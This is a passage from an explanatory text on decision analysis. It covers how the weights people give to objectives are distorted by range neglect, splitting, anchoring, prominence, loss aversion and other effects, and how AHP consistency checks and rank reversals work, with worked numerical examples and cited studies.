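When the range of an objective shrinks, its weight should shrink too, as the weight on salary did when the best-paid jobs fell away, but people adjust their weights too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared people's weights with those the theory requires. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 if people leave their weights unchanged and 1 if they adjust them fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, puts the average index in their study at 0.34. The error was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

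The wording of the question makes a large difference. According to Monat, the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* gave an index of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take more account of ranges when a task makes them do more to compare improvements on different objectives. A question about importance in the abstract doesn't require that comparison, so people can answer from a general attitude or with a range of their own in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that their participants had their own range in mind and saw no reason to revise their weights after minor changes in the options. If so, the answers were sensible, and the error comes from applying them to a different range.

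Objectives that barely distinguish the options therefore get too much weight. In Monat's example, a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. If price is scored from 0 to 10 across this $200 range and its weight stays at 0.7, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0. Fully adjusting the weight for the narrow range lowers it to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But with an index of 0.62, as in Fischer's swing weighting, Monat calculates a weight of 0.51 for price, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

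Similar mismatches occur in real decisions. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) cites a wind-farm analysis in which one stakeholder gave a one-point improvement in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

### Splitting and the pull towards equal weights

Analysts also decide how finely to divide the objectives. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described in three, four, five or six parts. People gave more total weight to the objectives described in more detail.

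Suppose a job seeker gives pay 100 points and working conditions 80, so working conditions have a weight of 0.44. The analyst then splits working conditions into hours and colleagues. The two parts would have to share the 80 points to keep the weight at 0.44. If she gives them 70 and 60 because both matter to her, their combined weight is 0.57. Overlooking ranges could be enough to cause this effect, because each part covers only some of the improvement that the whole objective covered.

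Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer another explanation. They conjecture that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little towards their own preferences. If n is the number of objectives and a is the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1, a simple version of this idea is

stated weight = (1 − a) × intended weight + a/n

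An objective with an intended weight of 0.4, one competitor and a pull of 0.2 gets a stated weight of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2/2 = 0.42. If the analyst splits it into three parts, those parts make up three of the four objectives, and their combined stated weight rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2/4 = 0.47. The same pull also brings weights closer together, because it raises those below the average and lowers those above it.

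### Do individuals behave like the averages?

The early splitting studies mostly reported average weights over large groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that such averages do not describe individual behavior. Averages tend towards equal weights, as in the diabetes survey, and they do not show how many people changed their answers, in which direction or why.

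The objection is right about what averages hide, but averaging can't create a splitting effect on its own. If each person's weights on the parts add up to their weight on the whole, the averages add up too. So if an average effect isn't due to chance, at least some people gave inconsistent weights.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen then ran an experiment with Hans Vrolijk to look at individuals. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives an example in which an objective with four parts had an average weight of about 0.5 when participants weighted it as a whole, but 0.64 when the researchers added up the weights of its parts. One participant in that average was almost perfectly consistent, with weights of 0.77 and 0.79. Across participants, splitting an objective into parts raised some weights and lowered others.

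Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers mainly to express an order, and that dividing by the total turns this habit into a bias. The centroid formula, which uses only the order, shows how splitting an item can lower its weight. Suppose someone gives working conditions a weight of 0.6 and pay 0.4. Working conditions rank first of two, so the formula gives them 0.75. If working conditions are then split into two parts worth 0.3 each, pay ranks first of three and gets 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for the two parts together. The weight on working conditions has nearly halved, although the person has been consistent. If working conditions had started in second place, with a weight of 0.25, the same split would have raised it to 0.39.

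In some groups, however, the bias is widespread and in one direction. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested students and local residents on a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. For nearly all the residents, an objective's total weight grew in proportion to the number of parts it was split into, as it would if they had given every part the same number of points.

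### Trees of objectives in real applications

Most of this evidence comes from experiments, many of them with students and invented decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 61 environmental and energy applications, which supplied 230 sets of weights. Analysts in such projects usually arrange the objectives in a tree, with broad ones such as environment and cost at the top and detailed ones below. People weight the broad objectives first, then the detailed ones within each branch. Each detailed objective's final weight is its weight within the branch multiplied by the weight of the broad objective above it.

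When people weight the branches first, a tendency towards equal weights works against the parts of a large branch. Marttunen and colleagues imagine one branch with two parts and another with five, all seven equally important. The larger branch should then get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. If people weight the two branches equally instead, each part of the small branch gets 0.25 and each part of the large one gets 0.10. Splitting an objective therefore tends to raise its total weight when people weight all the parts together, but can leave its parts with too little when people weight the branches first.

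The applications fit this prediction. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights suitable for the test, objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal total weights. In 20 sets, the detailed objective with the highest weight was not in the branch with the highest weight. In 17 of those 20, it was in the smallest branch.

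Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias, but their data can't show how much of it is bias. Dividing an objective finely creates smaller parts, which should get smaller weights anyway. The same people would have to weight the same objectives in a differently arranged tree, as in the splitting experiments, to separate the two explanations. The applications do show that the pattern is common outside the laboratory.

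Only 5% of the study's 96 sets of weights for two to four broad objectives were close to equal. On average, the lowest weight in a set was 0.15 and the highest was 0.43. This rules out a strong form of the tendency toward equal weights, in which people divide the weight evenly. A partial pull could still be present, because nobody knows how uneven the weights would have been without it.

### Starting numbers and starting levels

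When people adjust a number, they often stop too close to where they began, which psychologists call anchoring. Stopping too soon gives the important objectives too few points in SMART, which starts from a score of 10, and the unimportant ones too many in swing weighting, which starts from 100. Both errors make the weights too similar, but the effect is stronger in swing weighting because a step of the same number of points changes the ratio between weights less.

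The correct weights for people's preferences are usually unknown, so *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* (Rezaei, 2020) tested SMART and swing weighting by having students estimate quantities with known values. Both methods overstated the small quantities and understated the large ones. The methods differed modestly, with SMART giving estimates about 0.02 lower than swing weighting for the smallest quantity and about 0.02 higher for the largest.

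*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) repeated the comparison with preferences, asking 146 students in Tehran to weight objectives for choosing between a bus, a rapid bus, a taxi and the metro. SMART again gave more uneven weights than swing weighting. The students also used the best-worst method, which is different from best-worst scaling. On a scale from 1 to 9, they compared the most important objective with each of the others, and then each of the others with the least important. The researchers expected the opposite starting points to cancel out, and this method did give the most uneven weights of the three.

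Researchers concluded that the best-worst method is less prone to anchoring. But it uses the same 1-to-9 scale that makes AHP weights uneven, so the scale could have produced this result even if anchoring was not reduced. Comparing the method with a version that uses another scale would help settle the question.

The trade-off method gives people no starting score, but they still adjust from a starting level. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to shops. In one procedure, participants improved their most important objective from its worst level until the improvement was worth as much as a full improvement in another objective. If they stop too early, the most important objective appears more valuable than it is, because a small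 improvement in it seems to match the full improvement in the other. In the other procedure, they improved each of the other objectives until the improvement was worth as much as a full improvement in the least important one. Stopping too early then inflates the weight on the middle objective.

The average weights on the most important, middle and least important objectives were 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 with the first procedure, and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 with the second. Sun and colleagues used each participant's weights from each procedure to rank simulated sets of five apartments. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.69, so about 15% of the pairs of apartments changed order. Combining both procedures gave weights in between for the top two objectives. We would expect that from a method that fits both sets of answers, so it isn't strong evidence that the combined weights are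 more accurate.

### Why choices favor the most important objective

Anchoring and the pull towards equal weights help to explain why points give flat weights. Choices appear to have their own tendency towards uneven weights. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two programs for reducing deaths on Israeli roads, then about 600 a year. One would cut deaths to 500 at a yearly cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 at a yearly cost of $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% took the program that saved more lives.

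Other participants saw the same programs with one of the costs missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Researchers call this matching, and the trade-off method relies on it. The more expensive program saves 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. Most people who chose between the programs accepted that price, but only 4% of the matching answers implied that it was worth paying.

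Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect: the more important objective counts for more in choice than in matching. In a choice, "it saves more lives" is a sufficient reason and easy to defend, and nobody has to work out how many dollars a life is worth. Matching forces people to think about amounts on both objectives. Researchers can't easily distinguish this shortcut from a strong preference by fitting a statistical model to people's choices. If many respondents just pick the treatment with the better survival rate, the estimated coefficient for survival will be large.

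This could explain much of the gap in the lung cancer survey, though that takes some extrapolation because giving points isn't the same as matching. The explanation is more plausible because Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favored the option better on the prominent objective more often in qualitative tasks, such as choosing, than in tasks that call for a quantity.

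### The objective that people adjust

The participants in the road-safety experiment who filled in a cost also answered in dollars, which may have made them think more about money. People tend to give an objective more weight when it is measured in the same units as their answer, an effect called scale compatibility. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, showed this effect in forecasts rather than preferences. People predicted companies' market values from the previous year's market value, given in dollars, and the companies' rank by profit. They gave the earlier market value about twice as much relative weight when they predicted in dollars as when they predicted a rank.

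Scale compatibility predicts that the objective a respondent adjusts in the trade-off method will gain weight, because the answer is a level of that objective. Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-offs Between Attributes*, varied which objective people adjusted and found that the implied rates of exchange changed in this direction. The results of Sun and colleagues also fit the prediction, since the adjusted objective gained weight whether it was the most important one or the middle one. Their experiment therefore shows that the choice of reference objective matters, but it doesn't show whether people stopped adjusting too early or paid more attention to the objective they were adjusting.

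Trade-off answers also depend on what people feel they are giving up. Losses usually count for more than gains of the same size (loss aversion). In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) asked people to choose between two jobs, one with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, the other more sociable but with a 60-minute commute. When people imagined leaving an isolated job 10 minutes away, 70% chose the shorter commute. When they imagined leaving a very sociable job 80 minutes away, only 33% did. The two jobs on offer were the same, but people would lose commuting time in the first case and social contact in the second.

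The effect on weights can be large. Someone might accept a pay cut of at most $6,000 to save an hour of commuting, but want $15,000 more to commute for an extra hour. If salaries vary by $20,000 and commutes by two hours, the first answer implies a weight of 0.38 for commuting and the second implies 0.60. Each answer puts more weight on the objective that the person would lose on. Scale compatibility can strengthen or weaken this effect, depending on whether people adjust the objective they give up or the one they gain.

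### Judging options together or one at a time

Some objectives are hard to judge without a comparison. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

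When people judge an option by itself, they give more weight to objectives that are easy to evaluate. Anyone can tell that a torn cover on a music dictionary is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Comparing dictionaries helps them judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight. People can therefore weight objectives differently when they rate single options, such as the college applicants in Schoemaker and Waid's experiment, than when they see options side by side in a choice experiment.

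This is related to the neglect of ranges, because people can also use a range to judge whether a difference is large. Monat cites an experiment by Yeung and Soman in which people responded more to changes in range when an objective was easier to evaluate.

### What training and better questions can change

The table shows which way each cause is likely to push the weights. A dash means the experiments above give no clear direction. Some entries, especially those for loss aversion and judging options together, follow from the mechanism rather than from direct comparisons of weights.

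| Cause | Ratings and points | AHP | Trade-off method | Choices between whole options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking ranges | Too much weight on narrow ranges, especially in direct rating | The same if questions omit the ranges | The same, but weaker | – |
| Splitting | Divided objective usually gains | Parts of a large branch can lose | – | – |
| Pull towards equal weights | Flatter weights | Flatter weights within each branch | – | – |
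| Anchoring | Flatter weights, especially in swing weighting | – | Adjusted objective may gain | – |
| Prominence | Top objective gets less than in choices | – | Top objective gets less than in choices | Top objective gains |
| Scale compatibility | – | – | Adjusted objective gains | – |
| Loss aversion | – | – | Objective given up gains | Objective given up gains if people start from an existing option |
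| Judging options together | Hard-to-judge objectives lose if people rate options singly | – | Hard-to-judge objectives gain | Hard-to-judge objectives gain |

Changing the question has the clearest record of reducing range insensitivity. Moving from direct ratings to swing weighting or trade-offs raised Fischer's index from 0.12 to at least 0.62, though the car example shows that the higher value can still be too low. Showing people the ranges without changing the question may not be enough. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment, the weights did not clearly differ between participants who saw the ranges during the AHP comparisons and those who did not. Pöyhönen attributes this partly to the design of the experiment.

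Monat proposes changing the scores instead. The decision maker sets the ends of each scale from experience, for example $4,000 and $6,000 for the price of a television, and then gives ordinary importance weights. A $150 difference between two televisions then remains a small difference in score, whatever the weight on price. This suits people who have a stable range in mind when they talk about importance, but it depends on their using the same range for the weights as for the scale.

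Training has had mixed results against splitting. After instruction, most of the students in Hämäläinen and Alaja's study avoided the bias, but the local residents did not. The students' success is hard to interpret because, as Marttunen and colleagues point out, some of them were just trying to make the numbers add up. Doing so removes the inconsistency but may not bring the weights any closer to what the students wanted. Pöyhönen also reports that learning about the methods reduced biases in a small experiment, but calls the result very preliminary.

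Changing the tree may be a more dependable way to deal with the effects of splitting than training the people who use it. Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest balanced trees, in which the branches have similar numbers of parts. Marttunen and colleagues recommend trying to simplify any tree with more than 15 objectives, and asking people to compare objectives from different branches as a check. If someone's weights make a minor detail in a small branch count for more than a serious harm in a large one, comparing the two directly gives them a chance to correct the weights.

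Opposite questions serve a similar purpose in the trade-off method. An analyst can ask what pay cut someone would accept for a shorter commute, then what raise they would want for a longer one. Delquié later proposed bi-matching, in which people adjust both objectives at once, to reduce the effects of scale compatibility. Averaging two opposite answers is simpler, but it removes the bias only if the two errors are equally large. The difference between the answers is still useful because it shows how much the weights depend on the question.

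## Why can one person's pairwise comparisons contradict each other?

Asking a question and its opposite shows how much an answer depends on wording. Pairwise comparisons include a similar check because they produce more answers than are needed to calculate the weights. With three objectives, two comparisons determine the weights and the third checks the first two. With five, the respondent makes ten comparisons, although four would be enough.

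The extra answers can clash in two ways. In a cycle, someone puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. No weights can reproduce these answers, because A would have to weigh more than itself. Answers can also agree on the order but disagree on the amounts. The hospital planners in Saaty's example ranked three kinds of benefit consistently, but their two answers of 3 imply that the third should be 9, and they gave 5. Weights can match their order but not all three numbers.

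Cycles can come from slips, from comparing things that are almost equally good, or from following a rule of thumb. Suppose job A pays best, then B, then C. Job C has the shortest commute, then A, then B, and job B has the most interesting work, then C, then A. Someone who always takes the job that is better on more objectives will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* used this rule to design a test for 98 students, with options that differed in the risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days with migraine. But *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes genuine cycles as relatively scarce in human and animal data.

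Pairwise answers that don't multiply correctly are almost unavoidable. If someone says A is 3 times as important as B, and B is 5 times as important as C, then A should be 15 times as important as C, but the AHP scale stops at 9. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) reports that four objectives allow about 24 million sets of answers, of which only 343 are fully consistent.

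### How the AHP measures inconsistency

The measure uses λ, the number by which the AHP's table of answers, or comparison matrix, multiplies its principal eigenvector. If the answers fit together perfectly, λ equals the number of objectives, n. Otherwise it is larger. For the hospital planners it is 3.04 instead of 3. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, turned the excess into a consistency index:

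CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

The planners' index is 0.019. To judge whether that is high, the analyst divides it by the average index of tables filled with random answers, which is 0.58 for three objectives. The result is the consistency ratio, here about 0.03. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio of 1 means the answers are as inconsistent as random ones. By convention, analysts accept ratios up to 0.1 and ask people to reconsider their answers above that.

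With three objectives, λ depends on a single number r, the product of two linked answers divided by the answer they imply:

λ = 1 + ∛r + 1/∛r

For the planners, r is 3 × 3 / 5 = 1.8. If the three answers form a cycle and each is 3, r is 3 × 3 / (1/3) = 27. This makes λ 4.33 and the consistency ratio 1.15, which means the answers are less consistent than random answers are on average. The weights are then one third each, the same as if the person had called all three objectives equally important.

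The threshold of 0.1 is a rule of thumb. Obata and Shiraishi point out that Saaty's original limit had no theoretical basis, and that the same value may not mean the same degree of inconsistency in small and large tables. Schmidt and colleagues note that some researchers accept 0.2 instead.

Many analysts use the geometric mean, the pocket-calculator method from the hospital example, instead of the eigenvector, whatever the number of objectives. It finds the weights whose ratios come closest to the answers, measured by squared differences in logarithms. For the planners, it spreads the error evenly and gives ratios of 2.5, 2.5 and 6.1 in place of 3, 3 and 5. With four or more objectives, the eigenvector can give different weights from the geometric mean. Its weights can also change if the analyst enters the same answers as "how many times less important" instead of "how many times more important".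 Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give an example with five items and an acceptable consistency ratio of 0.08, in which this change puts a different item first. The geometric mean avoids this problem because reversing the question only inverts every weight ratio.

A case from NASA shows another difference between the eigenvector and the geometric mean. Astronauts compared features of a planned lunar station in pairs, saying only which one was more important or that they tied. In NASA's manual, every "more important" counted as a 2. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, tried other numbers for six of the features. The eigenvector puts trash removal ahead of a room table, by 0.163 to 0.162, when the number is 2, but puts the table ahead when it is 4 or more. The geometric mean ties them whatever the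 number. This example has limited practical importance, because any number from 3 upwards also puts the answers over the 0.1 threshold.

### The same words on two scales

The consistency ratio depends on the numbers assigned to the words as well as on the respondent. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's wording, the planners' answers are "slightly more important" twice and "strongly more important" once. The table compares these answers on the usual scale and the balanced one.

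| | Scale from 1 to 9 | Balanced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Patients compared with institution: slightly more | 3 | 1.5 |
| Institution compared with society: slightly more | 3 | 1.5 |
| Patients compared with society: strongly more | 5 | 2.33 |
| Answer implied by the two "slightly more" | 9 | 2.25 |
| Weight on patients | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Weight on institution | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Weight on society | 0.10 | 0.21 |
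| Consistency ratio | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

On the balanced scale, the planners look almost perfectly consistent, and their decision could also change. If one care plan were best for patients and worst on the other two objectives, and another were the reverse, the plan that favors patients would win 0.64 to 0.36 on the usual scale but lose 0.48 to 0.52 on the balanced one.

Other answers pass the test on one scale and fail it on the other. Suppose someone says that A is strongly more important than B, B strongly more important than C, and A very strongly more important than C. On the usual scale, the numbers are 5, 5 and 7, and the ratio is 0.16, so the analyst would ask for a revision. But no revision of the last answer would help, because even "extremely more important" leaves the ratio just above 0.1. On the balanced scale, the numbers are 2.33, 2.33 and 4, and the ratio is about 0.01. (Random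 answers contradict each other less on the balanced scale, so 0.58 is too large a divisor, but the right one would have to be less than a tenth as large for these answers to fail.)

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment also found more inconsistency on the usual 1-to-9 scale than on the balanced scale. With five objectives, inconsistency averaged 0.37 on the usual scale and 0.28 on the balanced one, on a measure from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that people choose words, and that the 1-to-9 scale attaches the wrong numbers to them. If so, some respondents fail the consistency test without having made a mistake.

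### What a low ratio can hide

A consistency ratio below 0.1 doesn't rule out a cycle. Suppose someone gives A a 2 against B, B a 2 against C, and C a 2 against A. They also give A, B and C each a 2 against D and a 4 against E, and they give D a 2 against E. The ratio is only 0.07, because the other seven answers are consistent with each other and bring it down.

Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, found a less visible contradiction. They argue that if a person prefers one item to another more strongly than a third to a fourth, the ratios of the weights should be in the same order. In one of their examples, the answers require both of these:

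w₁/w₃ > w₂/w₄ and w₃/w₄ > w₁/w₂

Multiplying the left sides of the inequalities gives w₁/w₄, and so does multiplying the right sides, so w₁/w₄ would have to be larger than itself. No weights can satisfy all the inequalities, even though the consistency ratio is only 0.03. In another example, with a ratio of 0.05, some weights do preserve the order of all the answers, but the eigenvector method doesn't produce them.

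Even perfectly consistent answers can be wrong. Someone who ignores the ranges can say that cost matters twice as much as size, size twice as much as character, and cost four times as much as character. These answers are consistent, but if all the houses cost about the same, the weight on cost is far too high. Saaty warned that improving consistency doesn't mean getting closer to the real answer. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 36 of 373 people gave perfectly consistent trade-off answers, and all 36 had rated their objectives equally important. Some may have meant it, but equal ratings are also an easy way to finish quickly.

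Inconsistent answers can also produce accurate weights. Saaty asked people to compare the brightness of four identical objects at different distances from a light. In one trial λ was 4.39, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.14, too high to pass the consistency test. Yet the weights were 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, close to the 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06 predicted by physics, because errors in different directions had largely cancelled out. Nobody can check preferences against physics, but the example shows that failing the test is weak evidence that the weights are bad.

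Pressing people to be consistent can therefore remove useful information. If the scale allowed fractions, the hospital planners could repair their table by changing any one of their three answers. The weight on patients would then be 0.56, 0.65 or 0.69, depending on which answer they changed. Each repaired table would have a ratio of zero, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the planners might have meant one of the others.

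Software can make such repairs without asking anyone. *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009) tested such repairs with graduate students who ranked cars. An algorithm produced a new ranking by removing the contradictions from their answers. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* reports that most of the 18 students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. The sample is small, but the students were judging results for their own preferences. Automatic tests are still used. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which weights the items in scoring rubrics for language models, revises the comparisons until the ratio falls below a limit or a set number of rounds has passed.

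Some researchers leave out respondents whose answers fail the consistency test. In Schmidt and colleagues' survey on rare diseases, the 0.1 threshold excluded 17 of 39 people from one of the main calculations. Relaxing it to 0.2 made no significant difference to the median weights and changed only the last four places in the ranking, so excluding so many people brought little benefit.

### When a new option reverses the ranking

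People have long disputed how the AHP combines weights with scores. Its original form scales the options' scores on each objective to sum to 1. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding an option can then reverse the order of the existing ones, even if the new option is just a copy of one of them.

Suppose pay and commuting have equal weight. Job A is three times as good as job B on pay, and B is four times as good as A on commuting. Then a third job appears that is identical to B.

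| | Pay | Commuting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two jobs | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| B, two jobs | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| A, with a copy of B | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| B, with a copy of B | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

A now ranks above B, reversing their earlier order. In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) concluded that the method's rankings are arbitrary. He blamed the assumption that people can weight objectives without considering the options, and proposed combining the AHP with multiattribute utility theory, the tradition that includes the additive value model.

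The example supports his diagnosis. Adding the copy cuts A's and B's scores on pay by a fifth and their scores on commuting by almost half, so leaving the weights equal makes commuting count for less. This is the same mistake as keeping an old weight on salary after the range of salaries has changed. If the analyst raises the weights to compensate, B stays ahead. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, also avoid reversals by linking the weights to how the scores are scaled.

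Saaty's *An Exposition of the AHP* (1990) and Harker and Vargas's *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (1990) replied to Dyer's article in the same issue of *Management Science*. Defenders of the AHP have argued that a new option can legitimately change the decision. A collector may like a painting less after learning that there are two of them. That preference is reasonable, but the collector could include rarity as an objective, whereas the job seeker in the example has no such reason to switch.

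Harker and Vargas countered that multiattribute utility theory allows reversals too. This is true if an analyst rescales the scores and keeps the old weights, but the theory requires the weights to change as well.

Saaty and his colleagues also offered a technical remedy, the "ideal mode", which gives the best option on each objective a score of 1. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, defend it as a way to preserve rank. It solves the problem of copies. In the job example, B wins by 0.67 to 0.63 with or without the copy. But a new option that beats all the others on some objective can still cause a reversal. If another job is twice as good as B on commuting but has only a tenth of A's score on pay, A moves ahead of B by 0.56 to 0.42, and the new job gets 0.55. The weights must therefore still change when the best level on an objective changes.

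### Why inconsistent choices can be informative

The AHP asks for ratios and treats contradictions as a flaw in the answers. Researchers who ask for plain choices usually expect contradictions. In a random utility model, an option's value at the moment of choice is

U = V + ε

where V is its stable value and ε is a random part that varies from one choice to the next, perhaps because the person's attention shifts. The person picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this gives the logit formula that analysts use for choice experiments.

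Cycles then occur even when the stable values rank the options consistently. Suppose A, B and C have stable values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The person chooses A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% of the time, and A over C 73% of the time. If the three choices are independent, they form a cycle about 21% of the time, close to the 25% expected if the person chose by tossing a coin. With stable values of 4, 2 and 0, the figure falls to 3%. A cycle is therefore a sign that the options are close in value, or that the person is choosing carelessly.

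Contradictory answers also show how strong a preference is, without anyone having to decide whether "strongly" means 5 or 2.33. If someone chooses A over B 70 times out of 100, the difference in stable value is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. If they choose A 90 times, the difference is 2.2, more than twice as large. If they choose A every time, the choices show only that the difference is large.

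The model measures the strength of preferences relative to noise, so a careful person with mild preferences can produce the same frequencies as a careless person with strong ones. This doesn't affect the weights if the noise is the same in every question, because the weights depend only on the ratios of the coefficients. Pooling different people's answers is a bigger problem, because 70 choices of A out of 100 may come from 70 people who always prefer A and 30 who never do.

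The same reasoning applies to ratio judgments if we treat each answer as a noisy measurement. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (Kułakowski, Pustelnik and Szybowski, 2026) estimates how likely it is that two items are in the right order, given the noise and the distance between their weights. Even very inconsistent answers can establish the order of two items whose weights are far apart, but when the weights are close, the order may remain uncertain even if the answers are fairly consistent.

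A person's choices may vary because their ranking changes, not only because of random noise. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, distinguish two ways to model variable choices. One requires the majority of a person's choices to be free of cycles: if they usually choose A over B and B over C, they must usually choose A over C. The other assumes that the person has a clear ranking at every moment, but that the ranking can change. Suppose someone ranks the options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. They prefer A to B on two days out of three, and likewise B to C and C to A. Their majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though their preferences are consistent on any single day.

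## What does the disagreement say about a person's values, and how can it be represented?

Suppose four elicitation methods give the same person weights of 0.50, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.75 on the first of two objectives, with the rest on the second. She has three options. The table shows each option's scores on the two objectives and its value under each weight.

| Option | Scores | Weight 0.50 | Weight 0.55 | Weight 0.62 | Weight 0.75 |
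|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

B beats C throughout. A beats B only when the weight on the first objective is above 0.571, so A ranks first with the weights from two methods, and B ranks first with the weights from two others.

How she should interpret the disagreement depends on what the four numbers are. They may be noisy or biased signs of one true weight, or she may have had no precise weight until someone asked. *The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Few people can be like the second umpire and know their weights as they know the multiplication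 table, since their answers change even when the method stays the same. The serious dispute is whether people have true weights that they perceive imperfectly, like the first umpire, or form their weights when asked, like the third.

### Noise around a true weight

If noise were the only problem, each method would be right on average, and the methods' average results would converge if people were asked often enough. But noise can also produce differences that look systematic. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examined a long-standing puzzle about gambles in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. People seem more cautious when they choose between a safer and a riskier option than when they state the amount that would make two options equally good. Many researchers took this as evidence that people have no stable preferences.

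Noise alone could explain the disagreement between methods. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the safer option. If their choices are fairly accurate, 90% might choose it. If their valuations are noisier, perhaps only 60% of the valuations would favor it. The gap would be large even though nobody's preference had changed. The minimum requirement for stable preferences is that each person favors the same option more than half the time under both methods.

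O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed 747 experiments. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in about 70% to 80% of them, but 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences. However, when they linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, and assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings. Choices were more cautious in about half of the groupings and valuations in the other half. They note that a rejection may also mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

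Noise can't fully explain the disagreement between weights. Symmetric errors would nearly cancel out in an average, but the gap between the weights from the lung cancer patients' choices and those from their points did not. Noise also wouldn't explain why changing the numbers the AHP assigns to words changed the weights so much.

### A true weight behind biased answers

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and incentives. If this "discovered preference hypothesis" is right, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question contain errors that experience can remove.

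The best evidence comes from gambles. Slovic describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino with two bets, one offering an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People chose each about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one. In 1979 Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate such reversals by ruling out 13 possible flaws in the earlier studies, but the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

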